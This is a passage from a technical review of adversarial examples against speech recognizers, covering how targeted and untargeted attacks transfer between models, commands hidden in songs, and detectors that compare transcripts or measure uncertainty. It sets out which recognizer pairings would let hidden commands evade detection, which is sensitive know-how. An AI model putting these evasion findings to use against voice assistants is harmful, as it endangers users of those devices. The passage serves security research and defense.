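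The Carlini and Wagner attack tends to stop once the recognizer rates the target transcript as only slightly more likely than the alternatives, which might explain why its examples work only on the copy attacked. Abdullah and colleagues therefore repeated the test with projected gradient descent (PGD), which works well against image classifiers, and kept only examples that the attacked copy transcribed as the target with more than 90% confidence. None of about 240,000 examples transferred.

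These totals overstate the evidence. The 17,243 examples come from only 1,078 pairings of a recording with a target, because the researchers saved several versions of many clips. Zero successes in 1,078 independent trials would be compatible with a true transfer rate of up to about 0.3%, though a detector that missed so few attacks would still be good.

Some examples transferred when the target was close to the correct transcript. Each target in this test was the recognizer's second- or third-ranked transcript, for example "Mary belittled a lamb" for a recording of "Mary had a little lamb".

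| Target transcript | Transfer of quieter, low-confidence examples | Transfer of louder, high-confidence examples |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizer's second choice | 6.5% | 40% |
| Recognizer's third choice | 3.0% | 31% |

Abdullah and colleagues attribute the difference between the columns to the decision boundary, the line at which a small change in the audio flips the output. The boundary lies in a slightly different place in each copy. A quiet example that barely crosses it in one copy may not cross it in another, while a louder example crosses it by a wider margin. An attacker who wants to fool two recognizers therefore has to make the perturbation easier to hear. Comparing transcripts works best against the perturbations that are hardest to hear.

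### Six factors in a digit recognizer

Adversarial examples often transfer between image classifiers, but targeted ones seldom transferred between older speech recognizers. Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, looked for the cause by changing one part of a recognizer at a time. They began with DeepSpeech, but transfer stayed at 0% whatever they removed, so they could not measure the effect of any single part. They then built a much smaller recognizer in which some attacks did transfer.

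This recognizer has about 250,000 parameters and transcribes one-second recordings of the digits one to nine. It converts the audio to MFCCs, and a network with a recurrent layer, which carries information from one time step to the next, outputs a character for each frame. The researchers trained five copies with identical settings and attacked each one, using each incorrect digit as a target. Among examples with more than 99% confidence, the other four copies output the same target 42% of the time on average. The researchers then made six changes to the original design separately, training five new copies for each.

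| Change to the digit recognizer | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Images of handwritten digits replace the audio | 19% |
| Trainable layers replace the MFCCs | 60% |
| A convolutional layer replaces the recurrent layer | 88% |
| One label for the whole recording replaces the sequence of characters | 99% |
| The vocabulary grows from 9 words to 30 | 19% |
| Each recording contains four digits instead of one | 4% |

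The biggest obstacles to transfer come from writing out a sentence. Nearly every example transfers when the recognizer outputs a single label, as an image classifier does, but when it outputs characters frame by frame, mistakes in a few frames are enough to make the target transcription fail. Longer targets are also harder to transfer. If each digit transferred independently 42% of the time, all four would transfer about 3% of the time (0.42⁴), close to the measured 4%. At the same rate per word, an eight-word sentence would transfer about once in a thousand attempts.

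MFCCs and the recurrent layer also hinder transfer, though less. Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues suggest that MFCCs smooth the input, so the network learns more robust boundaries. Their test with images is harder to interpret because they fed flattened pictures through a system designed for sound. An ordinary image classifier of the same size had a transfer rate of 100%, so the obstacles seem to lie in how recognizers process their input and output rather than in audio itself.

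These results also suggest that comparing transcripts should work badly for a device that sorts each recording into one of a few commands. Such a device resembles the single-label version, in which 99% of examples transferred. If its auxiliary recognizer were another copy trained in the same way, the two would agree on nearly every attack. Systems that identify speakers by voice without checking the words also output one label, and Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues note that attacks transfer between them.

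The percentages are weaker evidence about full-sized recognizers. The researchers changed one part at a time, so the experiment does not show how the factors combine, and any single change may make no difference in a large recognizer. They also trained several copies of wav2letter, a recognizer without recurrent layers, on LibriSpeech, and still no example transferred. They attribute this to the model's size, its vocabulary and the length of its sentences. Because most of the six factors also make recognizers more accurate, the researchers predicted that real recognizers would continue to resist targeted transfer. Their prediction depended on future recognizers learning in much the same way as the old ones.

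### Tests across different designs

A defender would normally choose an auxiliary recognizer with a different design from the protected one. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) reports only limited transfer between DeepSpeech and an encoder-decoder recognizer built from Transformers, networks that relate all parts of the input to one another instead of reading them in order.

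Olivier and Raj measured how far transferred examples moved the output toward the target. All the recognizers in the table were trained only on LibriSpeech, without self-supervised pretraining. The figures are word error rates, so an attack succeeds when the rate is low measured against the target text or high measured against the speaker's words. The rate can exceed 100% when the output contains many extra words.

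| Attacked recognizer | Second recognizer | Targeted attack: error against the target | Untargeted attack: error against the speaker's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, CTC | Recurrent encoder-decoder with the same encoder | 86% | 121% |
| Transformer, CTC | Recurrent encoder-decoder | 96% | 14% |
| Recurrent, CTC | Transformer encoder-decoder | 108% | 34% |

Without an attack, the second recognizers had word error rates of 4% to 5%. The untargeted attack therefore damaged all of their transcripts, and in the first row it ruined them. But the target sentence hardly appeared in those transcripts, even though the two recognizers in the first row share most of their parameters. This combination helps a detector. The auxiliary recognizer's mistakes under attack matter little, since they are not the attacker's words.

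### Commands hidden in songs

The main exceptions involve music. *CommanderSong* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) hid spoken commands in songs so that Kaldi would transcribe them, and also made versions that worked when played through a loudspeaker. Yuan and colleagues tried three commands from the loudspeaker versions on two products of iFLYTEK, a Chinese speech company whose recognizers they could not inspect. "Open the door" and "good night" succeeded 100% of the time on both products. "Airplane mode on" scored 66% on one and 0% on the other. Yuan and colleagues elsewhere define the success rate as the share of command words recognized, so 66% may mean that the product got two of the three words.

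None of the songs they tried on DeepSpeech worked. They then altered ten of them further with the Carlini and Wagner attack until DeepSpeech also output the command, and Kaldi still recognized the command in all ten. When Zeng and colleagues later followed the same two steps, their recordings stopped working on Kaldi. Ten songs are too few to show how often the method succeeds, but a detector that compared only Kaldi with DeepSpeech would have missed all of them.

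The transfer to iFLYTEK has two competing explanations. Abdullah and colleagues suspect that iFLYTEK used a fine-tuned version of the same pretrained Kaldi model. If so, the songs transferred only between closely related recognizers, and a defender should avoid an auxiliary recognizer derived from the same model as the protected one. Recognizers fine-tuned from a common model have since become widespread, and *TransferBreaker* (2026) addresses how to prevent transfer between them.

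Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, think instead that the songs transferred because their creators had made them robust to noise. They also think that the examples Abdullah and colleagues tested fitted one model too closely, and that the robustness of the adversarial features matters more for transfer than the similarity of the recognizers. Several of these researchers had also worked on CommanderSong.

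To test this, they started from the same Carlini and Wagner attack on DeepSpeech 0.1.0 and added a method for making examples robust. They hid ten commands in short song clips and tried the clips on two later versions of DeepSpeech and on Microsoft's speech service, through both its API and its website. Five of the ten commands transferred to at least one of these. The table shows the share of examples working on DeepSpeech 0.1.0 that transferred.

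| Command | Working examples | DeepSpeech 0.2.0 | DeepSpeech 0.3.0 | Microsoft API | Microsoft website |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is my car | 141 | 99% | 99% | 85% | 64% |
| How is the weather | 78 | 17% | 15% | 96% | 91% |
| Open the front door | 59 | 17% | 17% | 22% | 19% |
| Open the website | 69 | 0% | 0% | 43% | 4% |
| Turn off the light | 92 | 0% | 0% | 95% | 75% |

Attacks carrying the command "Turn off the light" transferred to Microsoft's service almost every time but never to the next version of DeepSpeech. This is hard to explain if transfer depends mainly on how similar two recognizers are. It also undermines the idea that a defender can just choose an auxiliary recognizer from another company. Zeng and colleagues had found that a minor update of DeepSpeech worked very well as an auxiliary recognizer, and for this command a later version of DeepSpeech would have been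 a better choice than Microsoft's service.

Chen and colleagues counted an example as successful if the command appeared anywhere in DeepSpeech's ten most probable transcripts or in the top five from Microsoft's API. A detector normally compares only the top transcript from each recognizer, so some of these successes would still have caused an alarm. This lenient criterion does not explain why their results conflict with those of Abdullah and colleagues, who also searched the top ten transcripts and found no successes.

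Other differences between the two experiments may explain why the results differed. Chen and colleagues used songs as host audio, so the attack had less competing speech to suppress than in an audiobook recording. Their perturbations were also loud, with roughly 6% to 41% of the song's power. They did not run the same test without the added robustness, so they cannot show that robustness made the difference. Their results still show that targeted transfer was possible with gradient-based attacks on older recognizers, at least for some commands and with more noise.

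Timing may also affect whether an attack transfers. Chen and colleagues noticed that DeepSpeech will transcribe "weather" even when an attack fits the word into about 120 milliseconds, faster than anyone could say it. Another recognizer may align sounds and letters differently, so it probably won't produce the same word. Chen and colleagues suggest that examples transfer better when their timing is closer to real speech.

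Chen and colleagues also tested Devil's Whisper, an improved version of CommanderSong. For two commands, "open YouTube" and "navigate to my house", they made examples for Kaldi that also fooled both Google's and Microsoft's services. A detector that compared Kaldi's transcript with those from the two services would have found that all three matched. Zeng and colleagues had not expected such an attack in the foreseeable future.

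### Kenansville and other untargeted attacks

Attacks that only need to spoil the transcript can avoid the transfer problem because they don't have to target a particular network. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) describes one designed to help dissidents keep their phone calls out of searchable surveillance archives. It removes the faintest components of the sound, which people barely notice but recognizers have learned to rely on. The title comes from a recognizer that transcribed "no evil" as "Kenansville", a town in Florida.

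The attack should work on many recognizers because it exploits a weakness they share. The researchers estimated how well examples made for one recognizer would work on another by counting how many had at least the average distortion needed to fool the second. They did not play the examples to the second recognizer. Examples made for Google's telephone model, the hardest to fool, had an estimated 42% to 87% chance of fooling each of four other recognizers. For examples made for DeepSpeech, the easiest to fool, the range was 3% to 31%.

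The attack's success may also depend on recording quality. When Olivier and Raj tried it on clean LibriSpeech audio, it barely raised the error rate until the distortion became easy to hear. They suggest it works best on speech that is already difficult for recognizers, which could include many phone calls.

Nothing in the attack steers the recognizers toward the same mistake, so a detector that compares transcripts would usually receive two wrong transcripts that also differ from each other. After the researchers altered a single speech sound, Google's recognizer turned "then the choreographer must arbitrate" into "Democrat ographer must arbitrate". Facebook's Wit reduced "masquerade parties tax one's imagination" to "stop". Google's transcripts stayed much closer to the originals on average, with a cosine similarity of 0.78 compared with 0.36 for Wit's (1 means that both transcripts contain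 the same words equally often). If a detector had used one of these services as the auxiliary recognizer for the other, their transcripts would often have been far apart.

So untargeted attacks, though they transfer easily, do not defeat this kind of detector the way transferred targeted attacks do. The detector fails if both recognizers make the same mistake or if neither outputs any text. In one experiment, Google's service returned no text for 20% of the attacked recordings, so the second case could plausibly occur. A detector would need a separate rule for recordings in which people can hear speech but every transcript is empty.

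Comparing two transcripts from the same recognizer works much less well than comparing two recognizers. Yang and colleagues' method, which compares partial and full transcripts, had reached an AUROC of 0.936 on earlier attacks, but when Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues tested it on this attack, it scored 0.527, barely better than guessing. A recognizer that consistently mistranscribes the altered sounds can make similar errors in both transcripts, whereas a second recognizer may make different ones.

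An alarm would not recover the spoken words, so a keyword search would still miss the call. But the alarm would mark the call as unusual, which a dissident may want even less than a correct transcript.

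## Targeted attacks that transfer between self-supervised recognizers

Recognizers like DeepSpeech learn only from transcribed recordings, and transcripts are slow and expensive to make. Self-supervised pretraining adds an earlier stage that needs no transcripts. Developers hide short stretches of a recording and train the network to predict them from the surrounding audio, using hundreds or thousands of hours of speech. They then fine-tune the network on transcribed speech, sometimes only a few hours of it. Pretraining has made recognizers more accurate, especially for languages with few transcribed recordings, but it has also made targeted attacks transfer between them much more easily.

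The best-known network of this kind is wav2vec 2.0, which takes in the raw waveform instead of MFCCs. A convolutional network detects short patterns in the sound, a Transformer relates them to the rest of the recording, and a final layer outputs characters using CTC. HuBERT, Data2Vec and WavLM have almost the same structure but differ in their pretraining tasks. wav2vec 2.0 learns to distinguish the right description of a hidden stretch of audio from wrong ones. HuBERT predicts which group of similar sounds the stretch belongs to, and Data2Vec predicts the representation that a network computes from the complete recording. WavLM also learns to remove noise.

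Olivier and Raj found the first sign of this transfer in 2022, when they computed targeted attacks on one wav2vec 2.0 recognizer and tried them on another. They measured the word error rate against the attack's target, so a lower rate means a more successful attack. For two recognizers fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, the rate was 48% in one direction and 61% in the other, compared with at least 86% between recognizers without pretraining. Attacks also transferred partly from a larger wav2vec 2.0 recognizer to a smaller one with different starting weights (63%), so a shared pretrained network was not essential, but they hardly transferred in the opposite direction (91%).

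### Results on twelve other recognizers

Olivier and colleagues followed this up with a stronger attack and more recognizers. They took 85 LibriSpeech recordings of three to seven seconds and gave each one an unrelated target sentence of similar length from another part of the collection, such as "He had hardly the strength to stammer".

The researchers computed each perturbation jointly on two surrogate models, the large versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. An attack that runs too long can exploit quirks of its surrogates that no other recognizer shares. To avoid this, the researchers tested each perturbation on a third recognizer, a small Data2Vec model, as the attack progressed, and kept the version that came closest to producing the target there. The signal-to-noise ratio averaged 30 decibels, so the speech had about 1,000 times the power of the perturbation.

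They then ran the same 85 files through 12 other recognizers. They define the success rate as one minus the word error rate against the target, or zero if that is negative. A rate of 50% therefore means that a recognizer output about half of the target words, not that half of the recordings produced the whole target.

| Recognizer | Audio used for self-supervised pretraining | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
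| HuBERT XLarge | Libri-Light | 81% |
| Data2Vec Large | LibriSpeech | 66% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base, fine-tuned on 960 hours | LibriSpeech | 56% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base, fine-tuned on 100 hours | LibriSpeech | 54% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | LibriSpeech | 51% |
| UniSpeech-SAT Base | LibriSpeech | 50% |
| WavLM Base | Libri-Light, VoxPopuli and GigaSpeech | 22% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | Common Voice | 20% |
| M-CTC Large | None | 7.5% |
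| Speech2Text | None | 7.3% |
| SpeechBrain Transformer | None | 6.5% |
| SpeechBrain CRDNN | None | 5.9% |

The rates were 88% and 87% on the two surrogates. The rate on HuBERT XLarge was nearly as high, although the attack did not use that model and it has about three times as many parameters as either surrogate.

The low rates at the bottom of the table may be partly due to chance, since two unrelated English sentences often share a word like "the". When Olivier and colleagues made the perturbation louder, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 22 decibels, these four rates fell to between 1% and 3.5%, while success rose on seven of the eight pretrained recognizers by up to 20 percentage points, widening the gap between the two groups.

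The first six recognizers were trained on the same audiobook collections as the surrogates, which Olivier and colleagues give as the reason they were easier to fool than WavLM and the Common Voice model. This can't fully explain WavLM's resistance, because its pretraining audio included Libri-Light, the collection on which both surrogates were pretrained. WavLM was also trained to remove noise, which may have helped it resist the perturbation.

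Many recognizers also use a language model, which corrects unlikely word sequences in the output. Adding one raised the success rate of targeted attacks by 8 to 17 percentage points on the nine recognizers tested with and without one. The targets were ordinary English sentences, so the language model corrected small errors in the transcribed target. If two recognizers make different small mistakes in the target, their language models may correct both transcripts to the same sentence, which could hide the attack from a detector that looks for disagreement.

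### Separating pretraining from accuracy

The pretrained recognizers also differed from older ones in size, structure and accuracy, and the attack was stronger than in most earlier tests. To isolate the effect of pretraining, Olivier and colleagues compared wav2vec 2.0 recognizers pretrained on 60,000 hours of audio, on 960 hours, or not at all. They used a simpler attack on one surrogate at a time. Few whole words transferred, so they measured success in characters. Even two random sentences share 15% to 20% of their characters by this measure, so only higher figures indicate transfer.

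Each row of the table is a surrogate, and each column is a recognizer on which the researchers tried the examples. Figures in parentheses are for attacks on the surrogate itself. "Base" networks have about 90 million parameters and "Large" networks about 300 million. All five recognizers were trained on the same 960 hours of transcribed speech.

| Surrogate | Base, 960 h | Large, 960 h | Large, 60,000 h | Base, none | Large, none |
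|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 960 h | (96%) | 45% | 29% | 8% | 8% |
| Large, 960 h | 47% | (67%) | 25% | 11% | 11% |
| Large, 60,000 h | 45% | 37% | (97%) | 7% | 8% |
| Base, none | 3% | 2% | 3% | (100%) | 23% |
| Large, none | 3% | 3% | 2% | 19% | (100%) |

Attacks transferred partially between all the pretrained recognizers. They did not transfer in either direction between a pretrained recognizer and one without pretraining, and transfer rates between the two recognizers without pretraining were close to chance.

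The recognizers without pretraining were also much less accurate, with word error rates of 9.1% and 11.3% on ordinary speech, compared with about 2% to 3% for the others. Olivier and colleagues therefore added a pretrained recognizer that they deliberately kept weak by giving it only ten hours of transcribed speech. Its error rate was 11.1%. Attacks computed on the Large pretrained models still transferred to it, with 43% of characters correct. This is good evidence that pretraining, rather than accuracy, makes a recognizer vulnerable to transferred attacks.

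Olivier and colleagues conclude that the surrogate must also be pretrained, but the evidence for this is weaker. When they used the weak pretrained recognizer as a surrogate for the two Large pretrained models, the success rates were only 13% and 6%, no better than chance. The surrogates without pretraining may also have failed because they were poor recognizers.

Transfer also depended on dropout, which switches off random units of a network and is normally used to stop the network from memorizing its training data. Olivier and colleagues kept dropout on in the surrogates while computing the perturbations. Without it, the attack fitted the surrogate faster but lost its effect on other recognizers. Their evidence for this is a pair of graphs for a single recording, so it shows the direction of the effect better than its size. They suggest that earlier attacks needed less noise on the attacked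 recognizer than theirs did because those attacks did not use dropout. Even with dropout, attacks on recognizers without pretraining failed to transfer.

### Exact targets and shared features

Olivier and colleagues explain these results with two ideas. First, the more exactly an attacker specifies the output, the more of the surrogate's learned features the attack has to exploit, and the other recognizer must have learned those features too for the attack to transfer. Second, pretraining makes transfer possible by giving recognizers more features in common. They tested the first idea in two small experiments but support the second only with an argument.

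Exactness might matter because speech recognizers have far more possible outputs than image classifiers. CIFAR10, a standard collection of small pictures, has ten classes for an attacker to choose from, while Olivier and colleagues estimate that there are about 10²⁶ sequences of five English words.

Their first experiment made an attack on images more exact by targeting the network's top *k* classes in order, rather than only the top one. For a picture of an airplane, the target might be car first, bird second and frog third. They computed the attacks on one network, tried them on a larger one and counted the share of ranks that matched. With *k* = 1, more than 30% of attacks transferred. As *k* grew, the rate fell close to 10%, the rate for random guessing. Success on the first network stayed above 95%.

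This fits their explanation, but the target probabilities may also have been too close together for their order to carry over to another network. The researchers drew them at random, so with five classes, the fourth and fifth highest would be only five percentage points apart on average. A small difference between the networks could swap those two even if both networks had learned much the same features.

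In the second experiment, Olivier and colleagues tried a less exact attack on speech, whose target was the correct transcript with the word "But" in front. They trained five small recognizers without pretraining, changing only the random seed. The attack nearly always worked on the recognizer it was computed for, and it worked on the other four 18% of the time on average (range 11% to 28%). They contrast this with the 0% that Abdullah and colleagues found for full sentences.

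That 0% comes from DeepSpeech, a different kind of network. The experiment did not include a full-sentence attack on the five new recognizers, so part of the difference may come from the recognizers rather than the target. But Abdullah and colleagues had found some transfer on DeepSpeech when the target was close to the correct transcript, so the general conclusion is probably right.

Small changes such as "lock" to "unlock" are a problem for transcript comparison. They already tend to escape the similarity score, and they may also be more likely to fool the auxiliary recognizer.

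The argument about pretraining starts from the redundancy of speech. People can follow a voice even after a filter has removed most of its frequencies, so a recognizer can learn to transcribe from only some of the cues. Two recognizers trained from scratch may learn different cues, and a perturbation that imitates the cues one uses may have little effect on the other. Pretraining a network to predict hidden audio is a harder task, which encourages it to learn as many cues as it can. Pretrained networks should therefore have more cues in common.

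Olivier and colleagues call this a hypothesis and say it would be difficult to test directly. Some of their other results are consistent with it. In one comparison, pretraining wav2vec 2.0 on more audio made it a better surrogate for four of the five other models, by 10 to 20 percentage points. The best surrogate was HuBERT Large, which was pretrained on 60,000 hours of audio. Attacks computed on it got 56% to 84% of the target's characters right on six other pretrained recognizers. But none of these results measures how many features two networks share, and they would look much the same if pretraining improved surrogates in some other way.

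### Choosing an auxiliary recognizer

Olivier and colleagues did not test a detector, so the consequences for transcript comparison are an inference from their success rates. If the protected recognizer is wav2vec 2.0 Large and the auxiliary one is HuBERT XLarge, the attack makes the first output 88% of the target words and the second 81%, so their transcripts will often be nearly the same. Their similar pretraining makes them poor checks on each other, even if unrelated companies or teams built them.

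A rate of 50% is less dangerous for the defender. An auxiliary recognizer that gets half the target words right usually outputs something noticeably different from the full target, and MVP-EARS raises an alarm unless the transcripts are very similar. But the rates are averages, so a recognizer could also score 50% by outputting the whole target for half of the recordings and nothing like it for the rest. Half of the attacks would then go undetected.

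A recognizer trained from scratch looks like a better choice. The four in this test seldom output the attacker's words, though they got most of the speaker's words wrong, with an untargeted success rate of 63% to 91%. A detector only needs the transcripts to differ, so this is enough. On clean audiobook speech, three of the four were about as accurate as the pretrained ones, with word error rates of 2.3% to 3.5%, so they wouldn't cause many false alarms there. They could do worse on noisy speech and less common languages, where pretraining helps most.

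### Short commands against commercial services

The defender's advantage shrinks if attackers don't need pretrained surrogates. ZQ-Attack, from *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, used four small recognizers without self-supervised pretraining as surrogates. It hid short commands such as "open the door" in songs, and the attacker sent no audio to the target recognizer while preparing the recordings.

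MVP-EARS failed to block any of the ten attack commands on four commercial services. Another 20 commands also worked on all four services, but the Carlini and Wagner attack, tested there for comparison, never did. The original ten commands also worked on all 16 open-source recognizers the researchers tried, including four sizes of OpenAI's Whisper. When the researchers played recordings through a loudspeaker, all ten worked on Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa, with louder perturbations.

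These perfect scores again required only one recording per command to work. Individual recordings transferred to the open-source recognizers 65% of the time on average. Ten of these 16 recognizers were larger versions of the surrogates, so the average may be higher than it would be for unrelated recognizers.

The 65% gives a rough idea of how many attacks one auxiliary recognizer could catch. If each recognizer outputs the exact command for 65% of the recordings, between 30% and 65% of all recordings fool both. At least 46% of the recordings that fool the protected recognizer therefore also fool the auxiliary one, so comparing transcripts would catch at most about half of the working attacks.

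The results seem to contradict Olivier and colleagues' claim that transfer requires pretraining, but the two attacks are very different. The ten original commands have only two to four words, so they are much less exact targets than whole sentences. ZQ-Attack's perturbations also start from a faint synthetic voice speaking the command, so they contain sounds that any recognizer has to pick up to transcribe speech. This would explain why a single surrogate was enough for 81% of the commands on average. It may also explain why more accurate recognizers were easier to fool. The researchers suspect that these recognizers are better at picking up subtle perturbations.

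People could sometimes hear the voice too. In a listening test with 38 participants, headphone listeners reported background speech in 46% of trials and could identify the command in 23% after hearing the recording twice. Through a laptop speaker, the figures were 15% and 4%. A recognizer that outputs the command is then partly transcribing something that is in the recording, so a better auxiliary recognizer won't necessarily disagree with it.

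### Whisper and audio-language models

Several transfer attacks from 2025 and 2026 target newer recognizers, but the results mostly measure how far the output departs from the correct transcript. They show which recognizers fail on the same audio, but not whether those recognizers would all output the attacker's words. If two recognizers produce different wrong transcripts, a detector could still notice the disagreement.

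*TransferBreaker* examines the common practice of fine-tuning a public model and keeping the result private. The researchers computed untargeted perturbations on the public versions of two Whisper models, a wav2vec 2.0 model and MMS, a large multilingual recognizer. They then tested the perturbed recordings on versions fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. The average word error rate rose from 16.4% to 92.6%, even though the speech had at least 500 times the power of the perturbation. Up to 1,000 hours of fine-tuning did not remove the weakness. Recognizers that two companies fine-tune from the same public model could therefore fail on the same recordings.

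The paper's defense trains the private model on attacks computed on the public one, among other measures, and lowers the error rate under attack to 27.8%. In principle, the same training could help a defender build an auxiliary recognizer that doesn't fail on the same attacks as the protected one.

Whisper was trained on about 680,000 hours of audio paired with transcripts, not through self-supervised pretraining, so it might be a good check on a wav2vec 2.0 recognizer. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) tested this with an untargeted attack that uses a language model to predict a live speaker's next words. Attacks computed on wav2vec 2.0 raised HuBERT's word error rate from 2% to 11.3% on average and to as much as 19%. Attacks computed on HuBERT gave wav2vec 2.0 an average error rate of 8.4%. The same attacks raised the error rate of the small version of Whisper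 only from about 4% to 4.4%.

Xie and colleagues attribute this to Whisper's architecture, since three other variants of the attack also failed on it. But Whisper also differs from the other two in its training and input features, as they point out, and the experiment can't separate these causes. The attacks altered only three seconds of each recording, so Whisper could also use the clean speech on either side.

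*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes another attack that transfers between differently trained recognizers. It alters the features of speech and then generates new audio from them. Examples made for the small Whisper model worked on larger and smaller versions of Whisper, and on HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. Most of the other attacks in the comparison transferred poorly from Whisper to those two. Whisper may therefore be a useful auxiliary recognizer against ordinary attacks on wav2vec 2.0, but its different training doesn't guarantee that it will resist every attack.

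Some of this work also bears on which features recognizers share. In *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, Jin, Su and colleagues (2025) modified existing attacks on DeepSpeech so that the altered audio also had to resemble a recording of the target sentence, as measured by the internal features of a pretrained speech network. This change raised the share of recordings on which the Carlini and Wagner attack ruined the transcript from 29.5% to 60% on Whisper and from 12.5% to 38.5% on Alibaba's service. Features from the network's lower layers, which describe basic properties of the sound, helped more than the abstract features of its upper layers.

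Two networks built for different tasks might share weaknesses if basic acoustic features are what recognizers have in common. The perturbations in this experiment were large, however, with about 13% of the speech's power. Jin and colleagues set a target sentence for each attack, but they counted an attack as successful on another recognizer if more than half of the characters in the transcript were wrong. Their results therefore don't show how often a second recognizer would output the target.

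Audio-language models take speech directly as input and can transcribe it and answer questions about it. Many rely on a speech tokenizer, which converts the sound into units a language model can process. In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026) computed untargeted attacks on several speech encoders together, including those of HuBERT and Whisper. The attacks transferred to commercial and open-source recognizers and to audio-language models, including Qwen3-Omni and Gemini 3 Flash.

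To look for shared weaknesses directly, Zhang and colleagues also compared the gradients of the different encoders on 30 recordings and extracted the single direction of change that the encoders had most in common. A perturbation along that direction alone gave HuBERT a word error rate of 155%, compared with 192% for the full attack. Removing that direction from the full perturbation reduced the error rate to 26%.

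This comes closer to testing the idea of shared features than anything in Olivier and colleagues' study, and it suggests that the sharing extends beyond self-supervised networks, since the comparison included Whisper's encoder. But the researchers also used HuBERT to compute the attack, so the figures don't show how well the shared direction works on a recognizer outside the group used for that computation. The figures also measure only the loss of the speaker's words. An attacker who wants two recognizers to output the same false sentence needs them to share much more than a single direction in which both fail.

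## Uncertainty in a digit recognizer: Bayesian networks, dropout and ensembles

To detect attacks without a second recognizer, Däubener and colleagues measured the uncertainty in the output distributions of the protected one.

Their recognizer is a small hybrid system for strings of digits. At each time step, a network turns MFCCs into probabilities for the 95 states of a hidden Markov model. A Viterbi decoder then finds the most likely path through the states, which gives the digits. The researchers built four versions with different networks. One uses an ordinary feed-forward network with two hidden layers of 100 units, which always gives the same output for the same audio. The other three produce several output distributions for every time step, so a detector can also measure how much the distributions differ.

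### Three sources of several predictions

An ordinary network has one fixed value for each parameter. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over the parameters instead, called the posterior, which describes how plausible each setting is given the training data. In principle, the network's prediction averages over every possible setting θ, weighted by its plausibility:

p(*y* | *x*, *D*) = ∫ p(*y* | *x*, θ) p(θ | *D*) dθ

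Here *x* is the input, *y* the output and *D* the training data. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a realistic network, so developers fit a simpler distribution to the posterior, draw a few parameter settings from it (Däubener and colleagues drew five) and average the predictions.

Monte Carlo dropout is an approximation that needs less computation. Dropout normally operates only during training, but here it stays on afterward, so each run uses a different random part of the network. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, justified this theoretically by showing that training with dropout amounts to approximate Bayesian inference. Däubener and colleagues averaged 100 runs, because five gave worse transcripts.

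A deep ensemble is a set of complete networks trained on the same data from different random starting values. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed it as a simple non-Bayesian way to estimate uncertainty. The digit recognizer's ensemble had five networks. Unlike the other two methods, an ensemble involves no randomness after training.

In all three cases, the final prediction is the average of *T* output distributions:

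p(*y* | *x*) = (1/*T*) Σₜ p(*y* | *x*, θₜ)

### Four measures of uncertainty

The first measure, entropy, needs only one distribution, so it also works for the ordinary network. For *K* classes, it is

*H* = − Σ over classes *c* of p(*y*_c | *x*) · log p(*y*_c | *x*)

Suppose a network chooses among four classes. If its probabilities are (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), the entropy is about 0.17 nats (the unit for entropy computed with natural logarithms). If they are (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), the entropy is about 1.28 nats, close to the maximum of 1.39, which is reached when all four classes are equally likely.

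The other three measures compare the *T* predictions with one another. Mutual information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions:

MI = *H*[p(*y* | *x*)] − (1/*T*) Σₜ *H*[p(*y* | *x*, θₜ)]

It is zero if all the predictions are the same, however uncertain each of them is, and it can never exceed the entropy of the average. The variance measures how far the probability of a class varies between predictions:

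variance = (1/*T*) Σₜ p(*y* | *x*, θₜ)² − p(*y* | *x*)²

The averaged Kullback-Leibler divergence (aKLD) compares each prediction with the next one drawn:

aKLD = 1/(*T* − 1) · Σ from *t* = 1 to *T* − 1 of Σ over classes *c* of p(*y*_c | *x*, θₜ) · log [ p(*y*_c | *x*, θₜ) / p(*y*_c | *x*, θₜ₊₁) ]

The table applies the four measures to two networks that choose among four classes. The variance is the average over the classes.

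| Predictions of the two networks | Entropy | Mutual information | Variance | aKLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | 1.28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 4.39 |

Entropy is highest when both networks are unsure, and the other measures are highest when each network is sure of a different answer. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, explain why this difference might matter. Some inputs are ambiguous in themselves, such as a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7, and even a perfectly trained network should be unsure about them. This is aleatoric uncertainty, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training data. If adversarial examples are unlike the training data, mutual information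 should detect them, while entropy would also falsely flag ambiguous inputs. Smith and Gal also show that the variance is approximately proportional to mutual information, so the two should give similar results.

### A detector fitted to benign speech

A recording has many time steps, so the detector has to reduce their entropies to one score. Däubener and colleagues used the maximum, which means that one time step with an unclear output is enough to make the whole recording suspicious.

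They then computed the scores of 1,000 benign recordings held out for this purpose, and fitted a separate Gaussian (normal) distribution to the scores for each network and measure. The detector flags a new recording if its score is too many standard deviations from the benign mean.

This is a one-class classifier. It is trained only on benign recordings, not adversarial examples, so it isn't tailored to a particular attack. Däubener and colleagues contrast it with earlier detectors trained for specific attacks, which they consider easy to circumvent. The detector also flags unusually low scores, so an attacker cannot evade it by making the recognizer's output far more certain than it is for real speech.

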